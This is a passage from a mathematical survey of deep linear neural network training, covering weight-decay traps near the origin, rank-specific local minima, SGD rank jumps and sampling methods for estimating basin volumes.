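The bracket is zero at two values of $w$ and positive between them. For $L=3$ and $c=0.1$ these values are 0.100 and 0.964. If $w$ starts below 0.100 it decays to zero, and if it starts above 0.100 it converges to 0.964, where the product is 0.896. The loss is 0.145 there and 0.5 at the origin. For $L=5$ and $c=0.01$ the smaller value is 0.22.

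When $c$ is small, the smaller value is about $c^{1/(L-2)}$, so the trap grows with depth. At $c=0.01$, the trap extends to 0.01 for three equal weights, 0.22 for five and 0.56 for ten.

For unequal weights, let $r$ be the distance from the origin. Multiplying each equation by $w_j$ and adding them up gives

$$\tfrac12\frac{d(r^2)}{dt}=L\,p(1-p)-c\,r^2 .$$

For three weights, $p(1-p)\le p\le(r/\sqrt3)^3$ by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, so the right-hand side is at most $r^2(r/\sqrt3-c)$. This is negative when $r<\sqrt3\,c$, so every start inside the ball of radius $\sqrt3\,c$ converges steadily to the origin. At $c=0.1$ the ball is almost as large as it can be, because three equal weights of 0.101 lie just outside it and escape.

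At $c=0.1$ the ball fills 0.5% of the unit ball, and at $c=0.01$ about 0.0005%. For any $L\ge3$ the same argument gives a radius of $\sqrt L\,c^{1/(L-2)}$. With five weights and $c=0.01$, the ball fills 2.6% of the unit ball. With ten weights, a penalty of $c=0.0001$ is enough to cover the unit ball.

These results are for gradient flow. Liang and Montúfar showed that, with large finite steps, the penalty also makes the boundary of the convergence region fractal.

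### From slow region to basin

The trap extends beyond the ball, and the delays of the unpenalised chain determine its shape. Near the origin the error is almost 1. Set $e=1$ and write $w_j=e^{-ct}u_j$. The decay term cancels, and $u$ obeys the unpenalised equation $du_j/ds=\prod_{i\ne j}u_i$, but with a different clock:

$$s=\frac{1-e^{-(L-2)ct}}{(L-2)\,c}.$$

This clock never passes $1/((L-2)c)$. If $u$ needs longer than that to take off, it stays bounded and the actual weights decay to zero. The trap therefore consists of the starting points from which the unpenalised chain would be delayed by more than about $1/((L-2)c)$ units of time. The penalty turns this slow region into a basin of attraction. With two weights, the clock has no upper limit, so there is no trap.

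For three weights and $c=0.1$, the limit is 10 units. The start $(0.1,\,0.2,\,0.2)$ takes off after 6.0 units and reaches a good minimum. The start $(-0.1,\,0.2,\,0.2)$ would need 12.1 units because its first weight must change sign. This exceeds the limit, so it decays to the origin even though it lies well outside the ball. The sheets of starts that lead to saddles in the unpenalised chain have an infinite delay, so they also belong to the trap, along with a thin layer on either side.

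### The share depends on the starting distribution

The next table gives the probability that independent Gaussian weights fall inside the guaranteed ball. The true share of trapped starts is higher.

| Standard deviation of each weight | Three weights, $c=0.1$ | Five weights, $c=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 99.97% |
| 0.3 | 4.6% | 24% |
| 1 | 0.14% | 0.13% |

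Within each column, the loss is fixed and only the scale of the starting points varies. Changing that scale moves the share from nearly 100% to nearly 0%.

Matrix networks have a similar ball. If $\sigma_1$ is the strongest mode, the inner product of the target with $W_L\cdots W_1$ is at most $\sigma_1(r/\sqrt L)^L$, and the same calculation shows that every start with

$$r<\sqrt L\,\Big(\frac c{\sigma_1}\Big)^{1/(L-2)}$$

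converges to the origin, whatever the width. This limits the theory of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because with a fixed penalty and three or more layers, every start at a small enough scale collapses to the origin.

Wide networks with Xavier initialisation start outside the ball, because their squared norm grows in proportion to the width while the ball stays the same size. Ziyin, Li and Meng nevertheless argue that standard initialisation can start inside the trap when the correlation between inputs and targets is weak. They estimate the trap's radius per weight as $(c/\sigma)^{1/(L-2)}$ divided by the width, where $\sigma$ is the strength of the correlation. In their experiment, ReLU and tanh networks with two hidden layers of width 32 kept outputting zero on the tasks with the weakest correlation.

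Their formulas suggest a simpler explanation for linear networks. At $c=0.01$ and width 32, the three-layer estimate implies that a standard initialisation starts inside the trap only if the signal $\sigma$ is below about 0.002. But without dropout, a three-layer network has a nonzero minimum only if $\sigma$ is at least 0.056. When $\sigma$ is below 0.002, the origin is therefore the only minimum, and a different initialisation would not help.

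Random starts are more plausibly trapped when the penalty is near the threshold where the nonzero minimum disappears. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, at penalties close to this threshold, some randomly initialised networks collapsed and others learned. *Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, far from the threshold, gradient descent with weight decay succeeds from standard random starts if the hidden layers are wide enough.

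### A local minimum for each rank

A matrix network has traps besides the origin. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) classifies every critical point of the penalised loss for any depth and any widths, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance.

Their first step is to show that all critical points are balanced. The manipulation that gives the conservation law without a penalty now leaves $c\,(W_jW_j^\top-W_{j+1}^\top W_{j+1})=0$ at a critical point. All layers therefore have the same nonzero singular values. If a mode of strength $\sigma$ has singular value $w$ in each layer, then either $w=0$ or

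$$w^{L-2}(\sigma-w^L)=c ,$$

which is the equation of the scalar chain with target $\sigma$. Below a threshold on $c$, it has a smaller and a larger solution. For three or more layers, the type of the critical point follows from these choices:

- If the learned modes are the $r$ strongest and each is at its larger solution, the point is a local minimum.
- If a learned mode is at its smaller solution, or the network has skipped a stronger mode, the point is a strict saddle.
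- Non-strict saddles exist only at the exact values of $c$ where the two solutions for some mode merge.

For almost every $c$, gradient descent with small steps therefore reaches a local minimum from almost every start. Which one it reaches depends on the start.

Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, give the penalties at which the minima appear and change order. With three layers, the minimum that includes a mode of strength $\sigma$ exists for $c$ below $0.472\,\sigma^{4/3}$, and learning the mode lowers the loss for $c$ below $0.397\,\sigma^{4/3}$. For the $2\times2$ network with strengths 2 and 1, this gives:

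| Penalty $c$ | Ranks with a local minimum | Rank of the best minimum |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.397 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| 0.397 to 0.472 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 0.472 to 1.00 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1.00 to 1.19 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| above 1.19 | 0 | 0 |

At $c=0.1$, the losses of the three minima are 2.5, 0.73 and 0.38.

As $c$ goes to zero, the minima of rank 0 and 1 turn into the non-strict saddles of the unpenalised network, with losses of 2.5 and 0.5. It is not known whether the plateau at 0.5 attracts a positive share of starts without a penalty, but it does with any small penalty, because it becomes a family of true minima. Ladewig and colleagues find that the curvature at these minima is exactly $c$ in every direction that involves only unlearned modes and idle units. The positive share does not refute the overfitting conjecture, since the volume of the basin may shrink to zero with $c$, like that of the ball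 around the origin.

The penalty also bounds the families of critical points, because only rotations inserted between two layers now preserve the loss, whereas any invertible matrix did before. Kamber and Parhi show that for almost every target, all global minima compute the same matrix. For the scalar chain, the curve of minima becomes a few isolated points, all equally sharp, with curvature $2c$ along the former curve.

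### Jumps between ranks

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, study matrix completion, where the network sees only some entries of a low-rank matrix. Every local minimum has an open basin, so gradient descent from Gaussian weights can reach any of them. They prove that, for small enough penalties and step sizes, minibatch noise can move SGD from a minimum to one of lower rank but never back.

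A downward jump happens when SGD by chance samples entries from only a few columns of the matrix for a long time. Only decay then acts on the weights for the other columns, and they shrink into the trap. An upward jump fails because, near zero, the data gradient in a network with three or more layers is of higher order in the weights than the decay.

Wang and Jacot see this as useful, since a network could fit the data first and then drop unnecessary modes. They concede that the wait for such a drop may be impractically long. In one experiment, all five four-layer networks jumped to a lower rank within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

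Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, report the opposite kind of jump. They propose that grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after the training error has levelled off, is an escape from a low-rank minimum. They trained three-layer linear networks with two modes. From random starts, the networks learned both modes within about ten epochs. When a stronger penalty had first collapsed the networks to rank 0, they stayed there for more than 7,000 epochs under the weaker penalty before they began to learn.

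The contrast between the two groups shows how much the starting point matters, but noise is a doubtful explanation for the escape from rank 0. Close enough to the origin, where minibatch noise vanishes, weight decay outweighs the gradient of every possible minibatch. Wang and Jacot's theorem covers only matrix completion with small steps and penalties, but the argument about decay near the origin does not depend on the task. The paper gives the penalty as 0.32 in its text and 0.03 in a caption, which makes its escape times hard to compare with the theory.

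## Estimating basin sizes by sampling

Few deep linear networks have an exact formula for the size of a saddle's slow region. In practice, one estimates the size by training from many random starting weights and counting the runs that stay near the saddle. Random starting weights will not land in a basin of zero volume, but some will land in the slow region around it. The useful quantities to estimate are therefore $p_T$, the probability that training stays near the saddle for longer than a time $T$, and the rate at which $p_T$ falls as $T$ grows.

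### Counting trapped runs

If a share $p$ of all starts were trapped, $N$ runs from random starts would all escape with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit of $p\approx3/N$ at 95% confidence when no run is trapped. Drug-safety researchers use the same rule to limit the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. At this confidence level, excluding a basin that holds a thousandth of all starts takes about 3,000 runs that all escape. No finite number of runs can show that the share is zero.

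Bayesian estimates have the same limit. *Bayesian Basin Tracking* (2026) divides the space of starting points into boxes, samples starts in each box and keeps a probability distribution over the outcomes. With a prior weight of one for each of two outcomes, 1,000 runs without a trapped start give an estimated trapped share of 1/1,002. Boxes are practical only in low dimensions, since dividing each weight's range into ten intervals gives $10^{12}$ boxes for the twelve weights of three $2\times2$ layers.

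A run that is still near the saddle when it stops may be trapped or just slow. In a chain of ten weights whose root mean square is 0.1, every run of a million time units would look trapped, although almost none would be. Since $p_T$ never rises with $T$, its value at any $T$ is an upper bound on the trapped share. An escape is easier to confirm, because a run under gradient flow can stop as soon as its loss falls below the saddle's.

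### Reading the decay

The shape of $p_T$ at large $T$ distinguishes the types of saddle.

| Saddle | $p_T$ at large $T$ | Plot of $\log p_T$ against $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| two-weight network | $1.27\,e^{-T}$ | line of slope −1 |
| origin of a two-layer network of width 2, two modes of strength 1 | $6\,e^{-4T}$ | line of slope −4 |
| origin of the three-weight chain | falls no faster than $1/T^3$ | curve that keeps flattening |
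| $x^2+y^3$ | tends to 1/2 | curve that levels off |

By the slow-share formula, the slope of the log slow share against $T$ at a strict saddle is minus the total downward curvature. If all descent directions are equally steep, this curvature is the index times the escape rate. A modest number of runs is enough to measure the slope when the index is small. Of 100,000 starts in a small disc around the saddle of the two-weight network, about 17,100 are still inside at $T=2$ and 2,330 at $T=4$. Half the logarithm of their ratio gives an estimate of 0.997 for the total downward curvature, with a standard error of 0.01, and the true value is 1.

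The slope depends on both the index and the curvature, so separating them takes a second experiment, in which the starting ball has half the radius and the exit radius is unchanged. Each descent direction doubles the share of long stays, so an index of $k$ multiplies the share by $2^k$. For the width-2 network in the table, where the index is 4, the share at $T=2$ rises from about 0.2% to about 3%. Dividing the slope by the index then gives the average curvature.

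Both fits assume that the curvature is the same for every run. The curvature can vary along a continuous family of saddles, and $p_T$ is then an average of exponentials with different rates. The flattest saddles dominate this average at large $T$, so the slope measured there underestimates the curvature at a typical saddle in the family.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

A larger index puts long stays beyond the reach of plain counting. At width 10, the network in the table has index 20 and $p_3\approx2\times10^{-21}$. Plain sampling needs about $1/p$ runs to see a single event. Multilevel splitting avoids this by writing the probability as a product of moderate ones,

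$$p_T=P(\text{stay}>T_1)\cdot P(\text{stay}>T_2\mid\text{stay}>T_1)\cdots P(\text{stay}>T\mid\text{stay}>T_n),$$

and estimating the factors one at a time. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, analyse a version that chooses the levels as it runs. Applied to a saddle, it works as follows:

1. Draw a few thousand starts, train from each and record how long it stays.
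2. Set $T_1$ to the time that three quarters of the stays exceed. Discard the other starts and replace them with copies of the survivors.
3. Move each start by random steps that preserve the initial distribution, and reject any step that brings its stay below $T_1$.
4. Repeat with the new sample until the level reaches $T$.

For $p=2\times10^{-21}$ this takes about 166 stages. Cérou and Guyader prove that, for large samples, choosing the levels this way is as precise as placing them optimally in advance. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, show that a variant which replaces only the shortest stay in each round needs about

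$$\frac{(\log p)^2-\log p}{\varepsilon^2}$$

draws for a relative error of $\varepsilon$, apart from the cost of sorting. In the example, an error of 10% takes about 230,000 draws, against $6\times10^{22}$ for plain sampling. The formula assumes independent draws from the starts that already exceed the current level. In practice, step 3 only approximates such draws, and each of its random steps costs a training run.

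Near a strict saddle, the escape component can replace the length of the stay as the score. Dixit and colleagues use this component in their exit-time bounds, and computing it requires no training run. Double-precision arithmetic also limits which stays can be sampled. Its relative errors are about $10^{-16}$, so the escape component of a generic start cannot be much smaller than that fraction of the weights. With downward curvature 1, this rules out stays longer than about 37 time units.

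Physicists have studied a related problem, in which trajectories move chaotically around a set called a chaotic saddle before leaving. The probability of a long stay also decays exponentially, so uniform sampling needs exponentially many starts. Leitão, Lopes and Altmann (2017), in *Importance Sampling of Rare Events in Chaotic Systems*, instead run a random walk over the starting points that visits long and short stays equally often. Under favourable conditions, the computation needed grows only like $T^2$. However, the steps of the walk must match the dynamics. If the walk proposes new starting points uniformly at random, the method is no better than uniform sampling. In the two-weight network, a start that stays beyond $T=10$ lies within about 0.00005 of the line $w_1=-w_2$, in units of the disc's radius, so steps across the line must be that small, while steps along it can be large.

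The evidence is weaker for slow decays like those near non-strict saddles. *Taming chaos to sample rare events* (2019) reports an efficient walk for one-dimensional maps with marginal points, where the map neither expands nor contracts to first order. A gradient descent step behaves the same way along a flat direction of a saddle. For two-dimensional maps that mix regular and chaotic motion, the walk still found long-lived trajectories, but it rejected too many steps to estimate their probability.

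### Why plain sampling fails in high dimensions

A basin of positive volume is easy to measure if random starts hit it often. The relative error depends on the number of hits, not on the number of weights. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) uses this approach for nonlinear networks by training between $10^4$ and $10^6$ of them from random weights and counting how often each learned function appears.

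The number of weights matters when the basin is small compared with the region sampled. With three $10\times10$ layers, a strongest mode of strength 1 and weight decay $c=0.1$, gradient descent from any start within 0.17 of the origin converges to zero. That ball fills about $10^{-228}$ of the unit ball in 300 dimensions. The whole basin is larger, but uniform sampling from the unit ball may never find a point in it.

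In *Structural analysis of high-dimensional basins of attraction*, Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016) studied packings of 32 soft spheres, where the basin of a packing contains all arrangements that relax to it. They found that the basins have a round core with long arms that get thinner. For disordered packings, most of a basin's volume lies at distances from the packing where only about $10^{-30}$ of the spherical shell belongs to the basin. Sampling such a shell uniformly would take about $10^{30}$ points to find one in the basin.

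Even a cube has most of its volume far from its centre in high dimensions. Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes*, use a cube as a test case because its volume is known. If each side has length 2, the largest ball inside has radius 1, but in 1,000 dimensions most of the volume lies about 18 units from the centre, in the corners. They drew $10^8$ random points from the smallest ball that contains the cube, and the estimated volume fell to zero at about 30 dimensions. At 500 dimensions, the cube fills about $10^{-156}$ of that ball. Even a sampler confined to the shell that contributes most to the cube's volume would need about $10^{76}$ tries per hit in 1,000 dimensions.

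### Biased walks from a known core

The remedy is to start from a part of the basin whose volume is known and to compare it with the rest in small steps:

1. Find the largest ball around the minimum that fits inside the basin. A formula gives its volume.
2. Run many random walks that reject every step out of the basin. A spring of stiffness $\kappa$ ties each walk to the minimum $x_0$, so that it visits a point $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\kappa|x-x_0|^2/2}$. Stiff springs keep a walk in the core. With $\kappa=0$ it roams the basin uniformly, and a negative $\kappa$ pushes it out into the arms.
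3. Let walks with neighbouring stiffness swap positions from time to time, so that a walk stuck in one arm can return to the core.
4. Estimate the ratios between the integrals $\int e^{-\kappa|x-x_0|^2/2}\,dx$ over the basin. Neighbouring walks overlap, so each ratio is moderate, and their product links the known ball to the whole basin, the case $\kappa=0$.

The last step is to calculate differences in free energy, which in statistical physics is the negative logarithm of such an integral. An estimator called the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio finds these differences by combining the samples from all the walks. For the cube, the error grew roughly in proportion to the dimension and was still below 10% in 500 dimensions.

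That run used 100 walks of 500,000 steps each, or 50 million membership tests. Each test for a cube is a quick comparison, but each test for a basin needs a full minimisation, which typically takes hundreds of energy evaluations. For a network of 500 weights, the same procedure would take 50 million training runs, or about $10^{10}$ gradient evaluations, which is feasible if the network is linear. For a million weights, the same rule would require 200,000 walks. Tests also take longest near the edge of a basin, because points on the edge typically lead to saddles, where descent is slow.

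Sampling works well for the weight-decay trap at the origin because each test can stop early. An explicit formula gives a ball inside the trap, so a test can stop with "inside" once the weights enter that ball, and with "outside" once the loss falls below its value at the origin. Without weight decay, basins can extend to infinity, like the two half-planes of the two-weight network, so the sampler has to measure a basin's size by its probability under a distribution of initial weights to get a finite value.

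Under SGD, a basin has no sharp edge, because training from the same weights may end at a saddle for one sequence of minibatches and at a minimum for another. Frenkel, Schrenk and Martiniani (2016), in *Monte Carlo sampling for stochastic weight functions*, replace the yes-or-no test with the probability that a run ends in the basin, and define the basin's volume as the integral of this probability. If a walk accepts a step whenever a single noisy run from the new point ends in the basin, it visits points in proportion to this probability. Such a walk moves slowly where the probability is low, so they use a walk that moves between clusters of test points instead. They checked this method on simple shapes in up to 20 dimensions.

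### Low-loss volume and basin volume

Most volume estimates for neural networks measure the region of weights with low loss, or with nearly the same behaviour as a trained network. A basin also contains the high-loss starting points from which training reaches that region. In the two-weight network with standard Gaussian starting points, about 3.8% of starting points have a loss below 0.01 and about 0.38% have a loss below 0.0001, yet half of all starting points lead to each of the two branches of minima. Raising the target from 1 to 3 makes the share of starting points with low loss about twelve times smaller but leaves both basins unchanged.

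In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate how likely randomly drawn weights, without training, are to behave like a given trained network. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Two networks count as behaving alike if their output probabilities differ on average by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

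Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions from the trained weights, measure how far one can go in each before the behaviour changes, and average this radius raised to the power of the number of weights. The estimate is correct on average but almost always far too low, because a few long directions hold most of the volume. In a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with 500 semi-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 0.1, a typical random direction gives a radius of 0.14, while a ball of the same volume has radius 0.32, so a typical estimate is too small by a factor of about $10^{352}$. The chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of $10^m$ is at most $10^{-m}$, so they treat the result as a lower bound, which they raise by sampling flat directions more often. As future work, they suggest measuring the set of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would give a basin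 probability.

Lau, Furman and colleagues study how low-loss volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), they define the coefficient $\lambda$ of a minimum by

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, $C$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive whole number. For $w_1^2+w_2^2$ the coefficient is 1, and for $w_1^2w_2^4$ it is $\tfrac14$. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the first loss is within tolerance on 0.008% of the square with coordinates between −1 and 1, and the second on 19%. To estimate $\lambda$, Lau and colleagues run noisy gradient descent while a spring holds the weights near the minimum, and measure how much the loss rises on average.

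Deep linear networks are useful for testing such estimators because their coefficients are known exactly. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports accurate estimates for networks of up to 100 million weights, but compares them with the smallest coefficient among all global minima, which may be lower than the coefficient at the minimum tested. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) construct minima whose own coefficient is known, in networks of up to 100 million weights for the most degenerate minima and about 10,000 for the others. They tested five samplers. Each was accurate at some step size, but two that rescale the step for each weight were accurate over a wider range. Many runs of plain noisy gradient descent diverged even at the step sizes that gave the right average. No theory yet explains why these samplers work here, because the gradient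 of a deep linear network grows too fast for the existing convergence theorems to apply.

Even an accurate coefficient does not give the size of a basin. It also does not apply to a saddle, because some nearby weights have lower loss than the saddle.

### Where the Hessian fails

The volume estimate that needs the least computation treats the loss around a minimum as quadratic. The volume where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is then proportional to $|\det H|^{-1/2}\varepsilon^{n/2}$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $n$ the number of weights. Every minimum of a linear network with at least one hidden layer has zero eigenvalues, so the determinant is zero and the formula gives an infinite volume. Adding a small constant to the eigenvalues makes the estimate finite, but its value depends on the constant chosen. For example, a two-layer network with two modes and width 10 has 40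 weights and 36 zero eigenvalues at each minimum, so reducing the constant by a factor of 100 multiplies the estimate by about $10^{36}$. The volume in this network shrinks like $\varepsilon^2$, but the formula gives $\varepsilon^{20}$.

Leaving out the zero eigenvalues corrects the exponent, but it treats the valley of minima as straight and equally wide everywhere. In the two-weight network the valley is a hyperbola. Along the tangent at $(1,1)$, the loss exceeds 0.01 after a distance of 0.53, although the valley continues indefinitely. The half-width of the region with loss below 0.01 is 0.1 at $(1,1)$ but 0.014 at $(10,\,0.1)$. Curvature of this kind may explain a result that surprised Scherlis and Belrose. In a network of 4,810 weights, using the full Hessian to choose flat directions barely improved their estimate, whereas using only its diagonal improved it a lot. They suspect that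 the flattest directions at the trained weights are slightly misaligned with the longest directions of the surrounding region.

At a non-strict saddle, where the index is zero, the slow-share formula predicts that no trajectory ever leaves. This is true for half of the starts near the saddle of $x^2+y^3$ but for almost none in the chain of three weights. Jacot and colleagues note that in deep networks trained from small weights, the escape directions at the later saddles are also in the null space of the Hessian, where the first $L-1$ derivatives vanish, so the nonzero eigenvalues contain no information about the escape.

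Even a strict saddle can be misleading if its negative curvature is weak. In the example of three $2\times2$ layers with $c=0.01$, the outer weights would take 391 units of time to grow from 0.01 to one half if they grew exponentially at the rate set by the saddle's downward curvature. They take 98, because all three weights grow together and this strengthens the curvature.
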